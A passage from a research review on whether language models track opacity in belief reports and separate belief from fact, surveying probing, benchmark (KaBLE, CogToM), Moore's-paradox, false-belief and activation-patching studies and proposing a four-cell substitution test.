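Context-dependence made the logic harder for both models, but the GPT-2-style model still did far better than chance. For the transparent logic, the probe scored at chance on the RoBERTa-style model's vectors, yet the model evaluated the sentences almost perfectly when tested directly. More elaborate probes scored up to 83.4%. A probe may therefore score at chance only because the information is in a form it cannot use. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which researchers can test only by altering the vectors and seeing whether the output changes.

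### Gagarin and the official language of Laos

For English, Wu and colleagues turned to existing models, GPT-2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters and BERT-large with 340 million. They generated pairs of sentences that differ in one phrase, a name in one sentence and a description of the same thing in the other:

- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", labelled non-equivalent
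- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", labelled equivalent

Pairing a name with a description avoids the dispute over whether one name can replace another in a belief report. The researchers also kept only facts that the model could complete correctly, for example by filling in "Lao" after "The official language of Laos is known as". A model therefore couldn't fail the test just because it didn't associate the two phrases.

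The probe scored 100% on these simple pairs for both models, but it could have done so by detecting only the verb "wants". To prevent this, the researchers joined each clause to a distracting one, so that every sentence contained both an attitude verb and an ordinary verb. "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" remains equivalent if "the official language of Laos" replaces "Lao", but not if "the first person in space" replaces "Yuri Gagarin". The probe now had to detect which clause had changed.

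Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. With GPT-2-XL, the probe usually labeled pairs "equivalent", so it was right on 85.3% of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5% of the non-equivalent ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that people without training would also tend to judge the pairs equivalent, but did not test this.

They also compared the vectors without a probe. They expected that if a model represented opacity, two sentences that differ under "wants" would have less similar vectors than two that differ under a verb like "starts". They found no significant difference for either model. After a correction that makes BERT's vectors a better guide to similarity of meaning, the opaque pairs were slightly more similar, the opposite of what they expected.

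Wu and colleagues concluded that the models could not fully reproduce the meaning of English. But in their own tests with an artificial logic, a probe scored at chance on a model that had learned the task, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. The English probe could also have failed for a reason unrelated to opacity. It received one vector per sentence, and if those vectors did not make clear which clause had changed, it would have scored 50% however well the model represented the verbs. A control task that required the probe to locate the change in sentences without attitude verbs could have distinguished this explanation from a failure to represent opacity.

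In a final experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the models themselves on the labelled pairs. Accuracy stayed at chance with up to 10,000 examples but approached 100% for both models when given enough examples. Networks of this type can therefore learn the labels, although Wu and colleagues warn that the models may have relied on an unidentified shortcut.

### Labels that ignore what the subject knows

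It is less clear that a model should learn those labels. Wu and colleagues called a pair non-equivalent whenever the swap occurred under an attitude verb. The items have no story, so the labels could not depend on what the subject knows. To justify the label, the researchers imagine that the woman is Gagarin's neighbour, who believes that the Earth is flat and does not know that he has been to space. She wants to meet him for dinner but does not want to meet the first person in space. But if she were a historian of space flight who wanted to meet him because he was the first person in space, both sentences would be true.

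The labels are defensible. When a sentence has no story, the natural way to apply the substitution test is to hold the identity fixed and let everything else vary, including what the subject knows. By that standard, substitution can change whether a sentence about wanting is true, but not whether a sentence about speaking Lao is. However, a model that learned the labels perfectly would treat the historian as if she were the neighbour, and it could learn them by memorising which verbs count as attitude verbs, since the templates used only seven.

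One of the seven is doubtful in any case. The researchers labelled "She dislikes Lao" and "She dislikes the official language of Laos" as non-equivalent, but many speakers would accept the second sentence about anyone who dislikes Lao, even if she doesn't know it is the official language there. Adults often accept belief reports in the same way when the report uses a description the believer doesn't share.

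### RoBERTa and the singing dentist

In *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (2023), Kamath and Bradford took a different approach, using pronouns in items such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her." On the de dicto reading, the dentist may exist only in Mary's beliefs, so "her" should mean Mary. On the de re reading, there is a real dentist whom the speaker could have met, so "her" could mean the dentist. Replacing "a dentist" with "that dentist" should allow only the de re reading, whatever the verb. The dentist is also real in "Mary sees a dentist singing."

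Kamath and Bradford used a version of RoBERTa with extra training on pronoun puzzles. They created 1,036,800 items by combining 36 verbs such as "believes" and "wants" and 12 verbs of perception with various subjects, professions, activities and follow-up sentences. For each item, they took the model's score for Mary (or John, in half the items) and subtracted its score for the other person, such as the dentist. The table shows the typical difference.

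| Verb | "a dentist" | "that dentist" |
|---|---|---|
| "believes", "wants" and similar | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| "sees", "hears" and similar | 2.6 | −0.6 |

Both the verb and the determiner ("a" or "that") shifted the scores in the expected direction. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between individual words, the effects were 2.58 points for the verb and 2.89 for the determiner, both highly significant. For a reader who combined the two clues, the verb would matter with "a dentist" but not with "that dentist". In the model's scores, the verb mattered about equally with both phrases. The interaction was 0.52 points, opposite to the predicted direction, and was not significant (p = 0.152).

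The non-significant result is unlikely to mean that the study was too small to detect an effect, because the standard error was only 0.36 points. If the verb effect vanished with "that dentist", it would have to be about five points with "a dentist" to average 2.58, and the data are far from that pattern. RoBERTa seems to have treated the verb and the choice between "a" and "that" as separate cues and added their effects.

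Even the effect of the verb is hard to interpret. The list of belief-like verbs includes "knows", which is factive, so in those items there is a real dentist whom the speaker could have met. Kamath and Bradford note that the effect might be specific to verbs of perception, and that they tested only one model with a narrow range of sentences. Some irrelevant changes also changed the scores. Replacing "John" with "Mary" as the believer reduced the lead by 1.27 points, about half the effect of the verb.

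The study also does not test substitution, because no item contains two terms for one thing. The pronoun depends on whether there is a real dentist, which is close to Quine's question of whether Ralph suspects anyone in particular. A model could answer every item correctly and still infer from Dana's belief that atlas is retired that she believes the production database is retired.

### Must neural networks fail?

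Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, tested substitution by giving a large language model short texts and asking what followed from them. In one example, Mary teaches her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, and the model wrongly accepts that she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. In another, John likes films about Billy the Kid, and the model infers that he loves films about William H. Bonney, although John may not know that this was the outlaw's name.

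In a third example, Sara believes everything Galileo says, and the model wrongly concludes that she knows that Mars rotates on its axis. Saba objects that Sara may not know that Mars is the red planet (opacity) and that believing something is not the same as knowing it (factivity).

Some of Saba's verdicts are open to challenge. He rejects the inference from "John knows Maria", where Maria is a dancer, to "John knows a dancer". But "knows" followed by a person describes acquaintance, and who John is acquainted with does not depend on how he would describe them. Saba explains that John may be unaware that he knows a dancer, but this does not show that John doesn't know one. Saba also says that Mary, having told her friends something about Madrid, told them nothing about the capital of Spain, though on a de re reading she did tell them something about it.

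These examples are hand-picked, so they do not provide an error rate. In every example Saba gives under the heading of intension, he considers the substitution unsafe. A program that rejected all substitutions would therefore have avoided these mistakes without understanding anything about Mary or John.

Saba makes the larger claim that the failures are inevitable because neural networks are "purely extensional". *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) argues that the networks "will always fail" to draw the right inferences in these contexts because they deal only with numerical values, and terms such as "16" and "√256" are equal only in value.

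This argument confuses the numbers inside a network with the values of the terms that the network processes. Every digital computer stores its data as numbers, including one that runs the symbolic programs Saba prefers. The simple program that keeps separate entries for what Dana believes about "atlas" and about "the production database" stores both entries as numbers. A language model also doesn't start from the things that words refer to. It receives "16" and "√256" as different sequences of symbols and has to learn that they have the same value. If anything, one would expect such a system to have more trouble finding the referent than keeping the descriptions distinct.

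In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave five language models a list of relationships among six people, and then a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend". One task was to name the person. The other was to write out the structure of the phrase, as friend(parent(amber)). The models averaged 95.0% on structure and 79.8% on naming the person. Thirty-two people, who saw only the shortest phrases, did better at naming the person (82.8%) than on structure (71.1%).

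When the phrase is in English words, a model can produce the structure just by rearranging it. Evelo and colleagues therefore ran a version that replaced names and relationships with arbitrary letters, which the model had to look up. The reported averages imply that the models still scored about 93% on structure in that version, compared with 66.1% on the person. The experiment doesn't test opacity, because it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, but it gives little support to the view that neural networks track only what terms refer to.

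Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model trained only on text may still be able to use words to refer to things it has not experienced. Someone who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can use the name to refer to him, because the name's history leads back to Peano, and perhaps the same is true of a model. Mandelkern and Linzen treat the ability to draw inferences between sentences separately, and expect that language models can in principle acquire it, since these models learn connections between words. A model needs this second ability to recognise that a substitution is unsafe.

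These points, along with the labels that GPT-2 and BERT eventually learned, are strong evidence against the claim that failure is inevitable. They don't show how often current models make mistakes like those Saba collected. A limited search found no substitution tests of models from 2025 or 2026. In *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, Baryshnikov (2025) describes difficulties that generative AI has with such contexts and argues that overcoming them takes more than analysing which words are likely to occur together. Researchers who study how models interpret people's beliefs have mostly used other tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on the subject and finds that most use false-belief tests, usually adapted from tests for children like the one with Maxi's chocolate.

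### A test with four cells

A better test would independently vary whether the verb is an attitude verb and whether the subject knows that the two terms refer to the same thing. The earlier tests left out the second factor, although the rattle study with children had shown why it is needed.

Suppose atlas has a faulty fan, Dana believes that atlas has a faulty fan, and Dana restarted atlas this morning. In one version, she does not know that atlas is the production database, while in the other she knows this and has it in mind. For each version, the model has to say whether each of the three claims remains true when "the production database" replaces "atlas".

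| Sentence | Dana does not know the identity | Dana knows the identity |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana restarted atlas" | Safe | Safe |
| "Dana believes that atlas has a faulty fan" | **Unsafe** | Safe |

Dana's belief about the fan is deliberately true. If it were false, a model might reject the substitution merely because the new clause, "the production database has a faulty fan", was false. Since that clause is also true, belief–reality separation doesn't help the model, and the only reason to reject the substitution is that Dana doesn't think of atlas as the production database.

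Since substitution is unsafe in only one cell, a model can reach 75% accuracy without combining the two factors. The table shows four simple rules a model might follow and the accuracy of each rule in every cell.

| Rule | Ordinary verb, identity unknown | Ordinary verb, identity known | Attitude verb, identity unknown | Attitude verb, identity known | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution is always safe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
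| Unsafe after any attitude verb | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Unsafe whenever the subject doesn't know the identity | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Substitution is never safe | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

The labels used by Wu and colleagues reward the second rule. Saba's examples of intension would reward the last one, which is the worst of the four overall. Even if the unsafe cell counted as much as the three safe cells combined, the second and third rules would score 83%, so researchers have to report results for each cell separately. They could also count a story as passed only if the model gets all four cells right. Each of the rules in the table would then score zero, and a model that guessed would pass about 6% of the stories.

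Asking whether Dana would agree with the new sentence works well for testing her belief but not for the control. If she doesn't know what atlas is, she would deny having restarted the production database, although she did. It is safer to ask in every condition whether the new sentence is true, and to explain beforehand that a belief report counts as true only if the believer would accept its wording. Adults should answer the same items, since some may ignore that instruction.

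The stories should also use invented names. Superman and Clark Kent appear in many discussions of this puzzle, so a model could repeat the standard answer from memory. With invented names, the story has to state that the two terms refer to the same thing, and a separate question can check that the model has registered this. Without this check, a model that missed the identity would reject the substitution in the unsafe cell and be marked correct.

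## Tests of whether models separate belief from fact

Researchers have tested language models for belief–reality separation far more often than for opacity. A model with this ability can give one answer about what a person believes and another about what is true. An assistant needs it to help Dana, because it has to represent both her belief that atlas is retired and the fact that atlas is not. But the ability is not enough, since the program that kept one record per machine had it and still got her beliefs about the production database wrong.

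It therefore helps to judge each test by what the believer gets wrong. In most tests, the believer is wrong about whether a statement is true or where an object is. Opacity matters only when the believer would not accept a true description of the object.

### The KaBLE benchmark

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Each task puts true and false statements into one form of question. The table outlines the main forms, with p standing for the statement.

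| Kind of item | Question in outline | Correct answer if p is true | Correct answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | "Is it true that p?" | Yes | No |
| Checking a fact after "know" | "I know that p. Is it true that p?" | Yes | None scored |
| Confirming the user's belief | "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" | Yes | Yes |
| Confirming someone else's belief | "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" | Yes | Yes |
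| Nested knowledge | "James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p?" | Yes | None scored |

The items about belief look trivial, because the answer is in the preceding sentence. For example, a user says they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, even though the claim is a myth.

The preprint covered 15 models, and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24. All 24 did worse at confirming the user's belief when it was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The averages below come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release for the journal article.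 "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction when the user's belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction when someone else's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models recognised false statements as reliably as true ones, and they had almost no trouble with other people's false beliefs. Only the user's false beliefs caused a large drop in accuracy, nearly as large as in the older models.

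As Nature Asia explains, the models corrected the user when they should have acknowledged the user's false belief. Scimex's news summary, *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, reported the opposite, that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief".

### Why a model might answer "no"

Losing track of what the user believes does not explain the wrong answers well. A model that could not keep track of a false belief while knowing the truth should fail no matter who holds the belief, but the newer models almost never failed when the belief was James's or Mary's. DeepSeek R1 also earned full marks in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) on stories in which a character has a false belief about where something is. Those stories resemble a famous test that was probably in R1's training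 data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A more likely cause is that the models were answering a different question. People rarely ask others to confirm what they have just said they believe, so a listener who assumes the question has a point may hear "Am I right to believe this?" and reasonably answer "no". The change from "Mary" to "I" also matters, because people often say "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains" to put the claim forward, which invites correction, while the same statement about Mary is usually just information about her.

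Some failures are harder to excuse in this way. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, one of the benchmark's creators, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asking, "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?" The question is about his belief, so the answer is 10%, but the model asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth. Still, it could hardly have rebutted the myth without registering what he said.

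Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, makes the same distinction between attributing a belief and checking a fact in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. He wants models to attribute the belief first, and considers their "premature fact check" a fault even when the facts are right. That seems correct for a model assisting a doctor, which may need to record what a patient believes about an illness before anyone corrects it. But the fault is in which response the model gives, and a developer would fix it differently from a fault in memory or inference.

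There is also a third possibility, which is that models keep track of other people's beliefs but not the user's. Suzgun and colleagues lean towards something like this, describing the difference between the first and third person as a bias. A follow-up question would help to tell the three explanations apart:

| What the model does | "Do I believe that p?" | "Does Mary believe that p?" | "What did I say I believed, whether or not it is true?" |
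|---|---|---|---|
| Loses track of false beliefs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Takes the question to be whether p is true | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Tracks other people's beliefs but not the user's | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

KaBLE's results are evidence against the first row, at least for the newer models, but do not distinguish between the other two. A model could answer the question in the last column by copying a sentence, so asking what the user would do because of the belief would be an even better test.

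High scores on these items are also hard to interpret, because the correct answer to every belief question in the first table is "yes". A program that always output "yes" would score 100% without representing anybody's beliefs. A fair test would include questions about beliefs the person had not expressed or had denied.

KaBLE varies whether a statement is true, but not how anyone describes a thing. Both sentences of a belief item contain the statement p in the same words. If Dana wrote, "I believe that atlas is retired. Do I believe that atlas is retired?", the program with one record per machine would answer correctly. An assistant that replied, "No, atlas is the production database" would be marked wrong, even though it told her what she most needed to hear. Neither answer would show whether the system understood that she does not think of atlas as the production database.

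### Does "know" imply truth?

KaBLE also covers factivity, the rule that nobody can know something untrue. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that most models lack a robust grasp of it. But the models were evidently sensitive to the verb. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that their accuracy in checking facts was high after phrases that imply truth, such as "I know", and lower after "I believe" or with no such phrase.

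Accuracy on these items is a poor measure of factivity, though, because a model can answer correctly without considering what "know" means. Suzgun and colleagues scored only the true statements, where the answer is yes whether the model reasons from the user's premise or checks the fact. The two methods give different answers when the statement is false. If a user writes "I know that humans use only 10% of their brains. Is it true?", reasoning from the premise leads to yes, while checking the fact leads to no.

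Tests could avoid the conflict by using statements that the model cannot check against other information. If a story includes the sentence "James knows that the side gate is closed" and nothing else about the gate, it follows that the gate is closed. This would not follow if the sentence had "believes" in place of "knows". A model that was asked whether the gate is closed, and answered "yes" for "knows" and "can't tell" for "believes", would have used the verb, since it would have no other information about the gate.

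Even a perfect result would leave opacity untouched, because factivity is independent of it.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that some sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," are absurd to assert even though they could be true. It can rain without the speaker believing it, and someone else can say, "It is raining, but she doesn't believe that it is," without absurdity. The usual explanation is that people present themselves as believing what they assert. The first half of Moore's sentence conveys that the speaker believes it is raining, and the second half denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if someone is only reading the words aloud.

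Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences: eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They put each of 200 propositions into three forms:

- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" (Moore's form)
- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" (coherent)
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't" (contradictory)

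The models had to say whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with Moore's form in between, which is how people rank them. No model family accepted Moore's form more often when its second half was reworded or when a clause about another gate separated the halves.

In another experiment, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." The worksheet setting raised acceptance of Moore's form by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. In another control, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet. Acceptance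 of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most models were therefore responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud.

This makes the charitable explanation of KaBLE's results more plausible. If models distinguish what a speaker asserts from what she only reads out, they may well treat "I believe that p" as a claim to check. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different models.

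Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach their verdicts by reasoning about the speaker. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other. Let s be Robin's situation, including her evidence and beliefs, and let u be something she might say. P(s) is the probability of s before she speaks, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if not. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

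- A literal listener goes only by truth: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)
- A speaker prefers the more informative of the things she may say: S₁(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) ÷ (the number of situations in which u is true)
- A pragmatic listener works back from the speaker: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

A(s, u) is 1 if the rules for what Robin is doing allow her to say u, and 0 otherwise. This term produces Moore's absurdity. Suppose the gate is closed, but Robin has no evidence or belief about it. Moore's sentence is true in that situation, so a literal listener considers the situation possible. But a speaker isn't allowed to assert what she has no grounds for, so A is 0 and a pragmatic listener rules the situation out. If Robin is reading aloud, A can be 1 even when the sentence is false.

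The researchers had each model play the speaker and the listener separately in 12 situations, then compared the answers. A listener that reasons about its own speaker should accept Moore's sentence in exactly the situations where that speaker would say it. This mostly did not happen. With reasoning on, the listeners in each model family accepted the sentence in 27% to 58% of the situations where their own speakers would not use it, compared with 2% to 34% with reasoning off. Moore's name also appeared in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Haiku, which suggests that they were recalling the paradox and applying a known rule.

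However, the mismatch is not clearly a mistake. It arose largely in cases like this one: a woman has seen the inspection reports for a glass skywalk but still cannot believe that it will hold. When the models acted as speakers, most had her say that the skywalk is not safe. When they acted as listeners, they accepted that she might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Some philosophers think this is a sensible thing for her to say, and a good listener allows for people who talk differently than it does.

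Moore's sentences vary what the speaker is doing with her words and whether she believes them. The belief is always about the same gate, described the same way, so the study, like KaBLE, does not test opacity.

### False-belief stories and the word "thinks"

Most other tests use stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on 12 such stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. In half of the passages, the first character sees the second one move the object and so has a true belief. The last sentence is either like "John thinks the book is in the ..." or like "John looks for the book in the ...". The versions also vary the order in which the passage mentions the two places, so a model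 cannot succeed just by choosing the place mentioned first or last.

The models did not write answers. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible endings:

- log odds = log P(old place) − log P(new place)

Positive log odds mean that the model gives a higher probability to the place where the character left the object, which is right if he missed the move and wrong if he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether he had seen the move. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 people who each read one of the same passages chose correctly about 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by roughly 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

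The researchers also checked whether patterns in language could explain how people answer. If they could, a model's log odds for a passage would predict people's answers just as well without the added fact of whether the character saw the move. For all 41 models, adding that fact improved the predictions. The sample left out the leading companies' closed models, which might do better, so the scores are not an estimate of what current AI can do.

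The wording of the last sentence had a large effect. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old place after "thinks" than after "looks for". Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models for this effect with the same 192 passages. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo 2 at four sizes, in billions of parameters (B), after its initial training on text.

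| What the character saw, and the last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, action verb ("goes to get") | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Saw the move, action verb | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

After "thinks", the 13B model apparently tends to choose the old place whatever the character saw. It chose the old place about four times out of five even when the character had watched the object move. Its excellent result in the second row therefore does not by itself show that it grasps false belief. The children who did well only while Susi did not know that the ball was the rattle had a similar pattern of results.

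Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from how people use "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so choosing "thinks" hints that Bo may not have gone. "Thinks" therefore often appears in ordinary text when a belief differs from the facts, and a model can learn that association without working out what the character saw. People in Trott and colleagues' data showed an effect about as large as the average across the models, so the association is not unique to models. However, people were much more sensitive than any of the models to whether the character had seen the move.

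Attitude verbs may confound any test of opacity by pushing a model towards reporting a mistaken belief. A model that rejected "Dana thinks that the production database has a faulty fan" might do so because of the word "thinks", not because Dana doesn't know that atlas is the production database. Versions in which she does know would expose the error, because the model would still reject the sentence.

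In all these stories, as in the one about Maxi, only the location varies and never the description.

### Altered stories and models that reason

Since 2023, critics have pointed out that small changes to a false-belief story can make a model fail. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on changes that had made GPT-3 fail, and gave them to models trained to reason before answering. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. They gave full marks if the answer and explanation were both right, and half marks if the answer was close or the model corrected itself when asked why.

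In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, and that the label would override his memory. When asked why, it noted that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself.

All the models passed the unaltered stories about a single character's false belief. The table divides the 14 altered items into the four that nearly every model failed and the other ten.

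| Model | Average on ten altered items | Average on the four hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the hardest items, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and gave the usual answer, that Adu would look on the chest, which was wrong. De Haan and colleagues think the difference from the usual story is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. If the flower is lying on top of the suitcase, for example, Adu will see it as he walks in.

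The comparison between the two versions of Claude suggests that reasoning helps, though ten items are too few to measure by how much. Kouwenhoven and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their data, models trained for reasoning did worse than the basic models when the character missed the move and the last sentence had an action verb. The two studies may be compatible, because training a model to reason does not necessarily improve the answers it gives without reasoning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the models could not reason before answering, whereas de Haan and colleagues let them reason first.

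These items vary where something is or what a container holds. The label on Jake's box describes its contents, but falsely. A test of opacity would use two true descriptions of the contents, with Jake unaware of one of them.

### A banana taken for a phone

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying a description. The benchmark has 8,513 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, from 46 kinds of task adapted from or inspired by psychology. Each of the 22 models tested answered every question five times, with the options in different orders. The strongest, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, averaged over 80%, while the Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%.

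The scores behind those averages varied widely by task. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about emotions a character is hiding, but only 62% on questions that require working out who saw or heard what. The models were instructed to give only the letter of an answer, without reasoning. If reasoning helps as much as it seemed to help Claude, these scores may understate what the models can do.

Among the questions are 130 about "identity false beliefs", in which something looks, sounds or smells like something else. In the published example, Zhuoying has never seen a banana, Yichun has never seen a phone, and Yating has seen both. Their mother brings in a tray of apples, bananas and pears. Three questions follow:

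- If Zhuoying puts a banana to her ear, why does she do it? (She thinks it is a phone.)
- If Yating does the same, why? (She is pretending to make a call.)
- If the mother does it, who will not understand? (Yichun, who doesn't know what a phone is.)

Only the first question is about a mistaken identity. The second is a useful contrast because the two girls do the same thing with the same object, so a model has to use what each of them knows. Before the final revision, two trained annotators agreed on 92.6% of the questions in this task.

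"Identity" means something different here than in Dana's case. Dana takes one particular server for another. Zhuoying has picked out the right object, the banana, but is wrong about what kind of thing it is, which is a property error in the terms used for Dana. Opacity can arise with either kind of mistake, as it did with the die that was also an eraser, but only if the answer to a question depends on how the object is described, and that isn't true of any of the three questions here. A model could answer the first by noting that people hold phones to their ears and that Zhuoying does not recognise bananas.

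With a few changes, the scene would still make a good substitution test, with the same four cells as the test about atlas's faulty fan. Suppose there is only one banana, and it is the only curved thing on the tray. Each girl in turn wants to put the curved thing to her ear, and does so. The table shows whether the report stays true when "the banana" replaces "the curved thing", assuming reports of what the girls want must use descriptions they would accept.

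| Report | Zhuoying | Yating |
|---|---|---|
| "She put the curved thing to her ear" | Still true | Still true |
| "She wanted to put the curved thing to her ear" | **Becomes false** | Still true |

Testing Dana's kind of mistake would require a different story, in which a person takes one particular object for another.

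## How models store what is believed and what is true

A model may correctly answer both what Dana thinks atlas is and what atlas is, but we can't tell from its answers how it keeps the two apart. It might store her belief and the fact differently, or store them the same way and choose between them when it reaches the question. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the numbers inside a model while it runs. They have learned a good deal this way about how models separate belief from reality, but much less about how models handle the names by which a believer knows something.

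### Copying red into blue

A model's activations are the vectors it computes for each word at each layer. Researchers test whether the model uses the information a probe detects in these activations by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a model the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" and ask what Anna thinks. The model answers "blue". They then copy a small part of the activations from a run with "red" in place of "blue" into the original run, leaving the rest unchanged. The answer becomes "red", so that small part controls which colour the model reports.

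The part they copy is not a handful of numbers picked from the list, because models usually spread a feature over many numbers. Instead, researchers look for a few directions, each of which is a weighted combination of all the numbers. Together, these directions span a subspace. Let h_blue and h_red be the vectors from the two runs, and let R be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The new vector is then:

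- h_new = h_blue + RRᵀ(h_red − h_blue)

Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The subspace here typically has eight dimensions, within vectors that have thousands.

A search procedure chooses R so that the swap changes the answer as often as possible, while the model stays fixed. The researchers then test the swap on new items and compare it with a swap that uses a random subspace of the same size. Even so, a search this flexible might find a way to change the answer that the model never uses without the swap.

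### Early evidence from two small models

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of belief inside Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers trained probes to classify statements such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" as true or false, both from Noor's point of view and from that of an onlooker who knows everything. The probes used the output of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

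Many heads contained enough information to judge the statement from the onlooker's point of view. For Noor's point of view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the model while it answered questions about what a character believes. They pushed the activations of selected heads in the direction that stood for "true for the character, false for the onlooker". They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B.

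| Model | Correct when the character missed the change | Correct when the character saw it | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

Steering along random directions made almost no difference, so the identified direction does influence the answers. But steering barely increased how often DeepSeek got both versions right. It seems mainly to have made DeepSeek give the outdated answer more often, much as the word "thinks" did in one of the OLMo models. Mistral got both versions right far more often after steering, so it must still have distinguished characters who saw the change from those who did not.

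### How a model looks up what Carla believes

Steering shows that a direction matters but not how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps for a set of short stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On their account, the model does the following:

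1. It gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance, which they call an ordering ID. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. The marker for "second drink" is stored at that address.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the end of the question. They match the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves the marker for "second drink".
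4. It uses this marker to look back at the story again, and retrieves the word "coffee".

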